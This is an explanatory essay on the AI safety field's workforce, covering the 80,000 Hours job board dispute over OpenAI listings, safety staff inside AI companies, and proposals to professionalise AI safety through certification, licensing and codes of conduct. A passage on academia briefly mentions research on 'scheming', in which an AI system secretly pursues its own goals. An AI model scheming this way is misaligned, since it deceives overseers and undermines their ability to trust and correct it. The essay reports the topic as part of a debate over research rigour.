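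80,000 Hours kept the listings but now said that it "posted" specific jobs at OpenAI instead of recommending them. It also warned readers of "concerns about doing harm" at all three leading companies. Several commenters doubted that disclaimers would stop readers from seeing a listing as an endorsement. One commenter proposed separating employers that 80,000 Hours supported from those where only the job might be worthwhile.

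The argument resumed in February 2026, when OpenAI agreed to provide models for the US military's classified network. Nick (2026), in *OpenAI from Non-profit to deal with the U.S. Department of War*, again called for removing all OpenAI job listings. A defender of the listings replied that OpenAI might build the most powerful system ever made, so it needed a good safety team whether or not anyone trusted the company. Another reader asked 80,000 Hours to state that reasoning openly and warn applicants that they would need to resist much of what they heard inside OpenAI.

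By March 2026, 80,000 Hours said on its *OpenAI* page that it recommended almost no jobs at the company, but it still listed 30 there in safety, policy and security. Later that year, it listed 28 such jobs at OpenAI, 28 at Google DeepMind and 39 at Anthropic. In July, *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) announced that the board would drop mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change, but it announced no change to the listings at AI companies.

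The critics therefore got the job board to narrow its listings and make its warnings clearer, but not to remove the AI companies. Nobody has published how many people got jobs at AI companies through the board, or what they would have done otherwise. The policy jobs deserve more scrutiny than the security jobs, because a company's policy staff may have to argue against rules that would restrain the company.

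### Safety staff inside AI companies

Habryka thinks some field-building is predictably very good and some predictably very bad. His rough test is where a programme sends people. It is probably bad if it mostly sends them to places that reward building more powerful AI or gaining personal power, and probably good if they go into positions where their main incentive is to help others understand the situation accurately. He cautions that no short rule fully captures his view.

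By this test, a fellowship that mainly supplies AI companies looks bad even if its graduates join safety teams, while one that trains journalists or independent evaluators looks better. The test is useful because it covers pressures that may change a person after graduation, which a job title doesn't reveal. But it is based on people's incentives rather than what they do. Independent evaluators have awkward incentives too, since they may depend on companies for access to models.

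*Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (80,000 Hours, 2023, revised 2024) gives the opposing case. Safety researchers inside a company can use its newest models, large amounts of computing power and information that outsiders lack. Some work, such as protecting a model from theft, can only be done there, and it helps even if the company is irresponsible. 80,000 Hours also says Anthropic's 2023 safety policy apparently prompted OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones. That example is weaker now that Anthropic has loosened its policy.

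The guide advises against most other jobs at these companies, because their main effect is to speed up AI. It also rejects the argument that someone else would do the work anyway, because a job offer suggests that the company expects the candidate to do it better than the next person, and high salaries suggest that talent is scarce. The same reasoning favours taking a safety job, provided the work really reduces risk. 80,000 Hours discloses that it has an indirect interest in the question because its largest funder has ties to Anthropic.

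Even someone who joins for good reasons may come to see the risks as smaller because of their colleagues, and valuable shares can make it hard to leave. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting other jobs to people who applied for safety roles. It advises employees to keep friends outside the company and save enough money to quit.

OpenAI's experience in 2024 suggests that safety staff have limited power when their work competes with products. The company had publicly promised 20% of its computing power to a safety team but reportedly did not provide it. Still, because they had worked there, the researchers who resigned could warn the public with inside knowledge.

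Field-builders should treat safety jobs at AI companies as one option for graduates, not the default. Fellowships can introduce fellows to independent and government employers before companies make them offers, and funders can help non-profits offer competitive salaries. Programmes should also report which teams their graduates join and follow up with them two years later, because someone hired for safety work may have moved to training new models by then.

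## Turning a community into a profession

A safety researcher at an AI company who thinks a model is too dangerous to release can argue with her manager, resign or talk to a journalist. A doctor who objects to an order can also point to a code of ethics and to a medical board that could take away his licence if he obeyed. Some people want AI safety to become a profession in roughly that sense, while others think the field would lose more than it gained.

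In *The System of Professions* (1988), the sociologist Andrew Abbott argued that the central feature of a profession is its "jurisdiction", or accepted control over a kind of work. Occupations compete for jurisdiction in law, in public opinion and in the workplace, as bioethicists did when they took authority over medical ethics from doctors. Shared training, entry standards, a code of conduct and an association help an occupation win and keep that control.

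### Which features AI safety has

AI safety has plenty of salaried jobs at companies, non-profits and government institutes, but little control over who does the work. No law requires people who test AI models to be qualified, so a company can give the job to anyone. Specialists from the older occupations of security and technical standards also have a claim to it. In 2025 Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and "standards" replaced "safety" in the American institute's name. The work continued, and Christiano was still in his post at the American institute late that year, according to Transformer. But the new names make it easier for security and standards specialists to lead the work.

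Training is short and varies a lot. Most technical staff have a degree in computer science or another science, and many add a course or a fellowship of about three months. A few universities have dedicated programmes, such as York's doctoral training centre in safe AI, but the field has no required syllabus.

Each employer also sets its own entry standards, often without explaining them. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and 7 people who hire or place them. Five interviewees on the hiring side described screening questions, such as which events an applicant had attended, that tested familiarity with the community more than professional skill. Three organisations had trouble judging credentials from outside the field. One applicant went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. Most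 of the applicants came forward after an earlier article on the same subject, so the sample probably overrepresents frustrated people.

Codes and certificates are most advanced in AI assurance, the business of checking AI systems and reporting whether they are trustworthy. For *Going pro?* (2025), Groves, Winecoff and Bogen interviewed 15 people with experience of assurance, model testing, standards or training. The paper names several organisations that already train or certify people, including IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The engineering association IEEE also has a certificate. In June 2026 the British government set up a consortium, led by BCS, the chartered institute for IT, to prepare a recognised assurance profession (BCS, *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*).

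| Organisation | Intended for | What it offers or plans |
|---|---|---|
| BABL AI, ForHumanity | AI auditors | Training and certification under their own programmes |
| IAPP | Staff who manage an organisation's use of AI | A course and a certificate |
| IEEE | People with at least a year's experience of using AI at work | A certificate in AI ethics |
| British consortium | People who check AI systems for clients | A voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework |

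The UK government plans to build a certification or registration scheme later, according to its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*. Nothing in the table would show an employer whether someone can do good research on alignment or control.

The nearest thing to a professional body is the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Stuart Russell chaired the committee that planned it in 2024, and it now has more than 2,000 members, according to CDAC Network, a humanitarian organisation affiliated with it. That is nearly twice McAleese's count of the whole field, partly because the association also attracts people who work on ethics and policy. Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm* reports that more than 800 researchers from 65 countries came to its second conference. Volunteers run the association and it refuses corporate gifts, according to Stellar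 Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), a summary of a members' webinar. Refusing these gifts protects its independence but leaves it little money. Nobody has to join to work in AI safety, so the threat of expulsion would have little effect.

### From a movement to a job market

AI safety is also becoming more separate from effective altruism. *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety* proposed that the two grow apart, with AI safety developing inside machine learning. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (October 2025), MacAskill wrote that AI safety had become a field with its own institutions, and that its student groups were often displacing effective altruism groups on campuses. This is his impression, though it agrees with Bergal's account of how people now find the subject. No survey seems to track newcomers' ties to effective altruism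 from year to year.

Pay has changed too. MacAskill estimated that a technical safety researcher could start on about $1 million a year at some employers, including shares. People can now take such a job because it is interesting and well paid, without believing that AI threatens humanity. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* describes joining the field as a fairly normal career change for some people but still a strange one for others.

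Hiring seems to have changed less than the applicants. The screening questions about the community's events and vocabulary favour people who already belong to it. One commenter on *New talent is coming to AI safety*, who had spent over 20 years in public health, said several people had told her that former government employees were too rigid for AI safety work. Her job had involved making quick decisions with too little information, which seems like good preparation for AI safety.

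Much of the funding for AI safety still comes from donors who emerged from effective altruism, so a researcher with no interest in the movement can still depend on them.

### Working outside academia

Celia Ford argued in Transformer that the field had cut itself off from universities and lost some of their strengths. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, which makes the criticism somewhat more credible.

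Ford acknowledged that avoiding slow publication had benefits. Hobbhahn, of Apollo Research, told her that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, by which time the leading models may have changed. Researchers who post their results online can get detailed criticism within days, and anyone can read the work for free. Personal ties also save time. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, said it was much easier to recruit someone he knew than to vet a stranger.

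The drawback is that ideas can spread among friends before anyone outside has tested them. Language researchers complained to Ford that newcomers to interpretability kept rediscovering existing methods. She also cited a paper that compared studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with attempts about 50 years ago to teach apes language. The ape researchers had read too much into what their animals did, and the paper warned that a close-knit group worried about AI could make the same mistake. When David Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish at conferences, some answered that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

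Readers of Transformer disagreed about how much of this was still true. One wrote that most MATS fellows publish at the main conferences, and that Britain's institute had offered £15 million in grants but could fund only half the projects it wanted to. Another thought the criticism was a few years out of date and doubted that academia would look less insular in a fair comparison. A third argued that fast-moving groups need to be insular, and that academics do only the cautious work that grant committees approve. But someone who runs a safety programme agreed with Ford that researchers spend too little time checking their assumptions.

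Most of the recent safety papers in the conference data came from outside the organised field. This supports the article's critics on one point, that safety research as a whole is not insular. Ford's description fits the organised field better.

More academic publishing would help only if the reviewing were good, and Ford reports that overworked reviewers increasingly hand papers to ChatGPT. *Disciplined iconoclasm* cites the economist Tyler Cowen's advice to "publish, publish, publish" and the philosopher David Thorstad's view that academic publishing adds rigour that blogs lack. Researchers can post a result immediately and submit it to a conference afterwards. For work that no conference would accept, a funder could pay a sceptical specialist from outside the field to check it.

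### The case for a profession

Outside review does little good if an employer can block publication. A former OpenAI employee told Ford that policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewed drafts, and that most comments from outside the research team were about appearances. Another former researcher said the company demanded much less evidence for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its dangers. A profession could require its members to report favorable and unfavorable test results by the same standard.

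Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham, wants to go much further and license AI engineers. Under her proposal, quoted in Security Boulevard's *Licensing AI Engineers* (2024), engineers would need a licence to build commercial AI products, would help write technical standards for each area of use, and would police one another. In Fordham University's *Fordham Professor Chinmayi Sharma Imagines a Hippocratic Oath for AI*, she adds that a professional board could decide which discoveries belong in public. She points out that a hospital can't keep a life-saving surgical technique to itself as a competitive advantage, whereas AI companies treat what they learn as confidential. Rashik Parmar, then head of BCS, noted in Tech Monitor that doctors can be struck off a register, and asked why AI professionals, who also affect people's lives, should not be registered too.

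Common standards could also help outsiders enter the field. One person interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* suggested learning from the Presidential Management Fellowship, a former American scheme for graduates of any subject. Applicants took a single national assessment of skills such as writing and analysing problems. Every federal agency recognised the result, and those who passed had two paid years to find out whether the work suited them. A shared test like this would spare applicants from proving themselves again to each employer, and someone in Nairobi could take it without having contacts in Berkeley. It could also make careers more stable, because a researcher whose organisation lost its funding would have a qualification that other employers recognised.

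### The case against

If the field had required a credential from the start, it would have shut out Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has no degree. MacAskill thinks the most valuable work usually comes from people who understand the whole problem and notice something important that almost nobody is doing. An exam can test existing knowledge, but it is a poor way to find such people. Belkin, a commenter on Schneier on Security's *Licensing AI Engineers* (2024), objected that licensing means getting the government's permission to work. This objection is serious in AI safety because a government that wants faster AI development could use the rules to keep out its critics.

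A comfortable career can also make people less willing to object. MacAskill gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, who put a large part of his family's wealth at risk to speak freely after leaving OpenAI. Someone who joined for the salary has less reason to do that. But high pay creates this problem whether or not the field has professional standards, and safety staff are already paid like members of an established profession, though they lack its protections.

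Employers may end up defining the work. The British consortium has an industry advisory group, and techUK's *DSIT's AI assurance roadmap takes its next step* says the group is meant to give companies that build, buy and deploy AI a voice throughout. These companies know what is practical, but they also benefit from undemanding standards. Would-be certifiers have interests too. Groves and colleagues found no agreement on who should certify people, and many interviewees suggested their own organisation.

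The most immediate danger is that standards will lock in immature methods. New York City requires employers to commission bias audits of automated hiring tools. The audits use an impact ratio, one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. A tool that picked 10% of men and 10% of women at random would get a perfect ratio of 1 but be useless for hiring. An auditor told Groves and colleagues that a company could meet parts of ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, with almost no work or an enormous amount. Another practitioner thought methods for testing AI agents were "80% non-overlapping" with those for earlier generative models.

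Groves and colleagues recommend separate certificates for different kinds of work, which would be easier to update than a single qualification. They also warn that if experienced people don't get certified, a certificate could become a sign of inexperience. It is probably too early to require any qualification for alignment research, because experts still disagree about what good work looks like. Rules of conduct are a better place to start, because people can agree that a tester shouldn't hide a bad result even if they disagree about the best test.

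### Could an employee rely on a code?

In medicine, a professional code gains force through licensing. The American Medical Association forbids its members to take part in executions, but it can only expel those who do. State medical boards have more power because doctors can't work without a licence. In 2007 North Carolina's board warned doctors that it might discipline anyone who did more than attend an execution, which helped halt executions in the state. Two years later the state's highest court ruled that the board could not punish doctors for taking part, because state law required a doctor's participation. A professional rule can therefore stop a powerful employer that needs a licensed person, unless the law overrides the rule.

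AI companies don't need a licensed person for anything. If a safety researcher refuses to approve a model, her manager can ask a colleague, and no licensing board will discipline the colleague for agreeing. Licensing everyone who writes code would do little to help, since AI agents now write so much of it. A law could instead require a licensed safety engineer to sign off on each major model before release. An engineer who refused for a good reason would then be hard to replace, because anyone else who signed would risk losing their licence.

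Insurance might achieve something similar without licences. John Beattie, another commenter on Schneier on Security, suggested making engineers' professional status a condition of insurance. Russell told the International Association's members how insurers set up Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical products after early wiring caused fires and deaths. An insurer could likewise refuse to cover an AI company that overruled its safety staff. This would work only if companies had to pay for the harm their products cause, and Russell complained that they routinely disclaim liability in their user agreements.

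In 2025 California passed SB 53, which protects certain safety staff at large AI developers when they report a catastrophic danger. It does not protect staff who refuse to do lawful work.

In late 2026, an employee who refused an order could not count on a professional code to protect her job. The International Association has considered a binding rule for its members on lethal autonomous weapons, modelled on the medical rule about executions. With such a rule, she could show that she was following a shared standard, and colleagues who had accepted it might refuse with her. Her position would be stronger if the association could also pay for a lawyer.
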